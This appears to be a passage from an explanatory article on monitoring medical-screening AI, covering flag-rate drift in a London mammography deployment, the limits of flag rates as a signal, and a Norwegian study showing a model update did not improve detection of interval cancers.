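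The AI's flag rate is another early signal. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at 12 London screening sites, with a threshold based on older mammograms. After two weeks, it was flagging 11.3 percent of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. New equipment was probably part of the cause, since in the earlier data the AI had flagged 6.3 percent of women scanned on an older machine and 10.9 percent of those scanned on its successor. The researchers raised the threshold, and the flag rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

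Flag rates had to be used because the women's outcomes were not yet known. But a flag rate does not show whether the AI is missing more cancers. It can rise because cancer has become more common, in which case raising the threshold is a mistake, or because a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious. Flag rates also varied widely from week to week, and the whole deployment included only 73 cancers found at screening.

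The pair's reliability can also change while the condition profile stays stable, because the profile doesn't capture changes within a category, such as thin cover growing thick, or changes in how much analysts trust the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* calls for a new paired audit after every change and predicts that this will be hardest where vendors update their software often.

An example from Norwegian breast screening shows why updates need a paired test. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers that the AI gave its top score from 87.1 to 93.5 percent. Radiologists were already finding these cancers. Among interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45 percent, so the update made no measurable difference.
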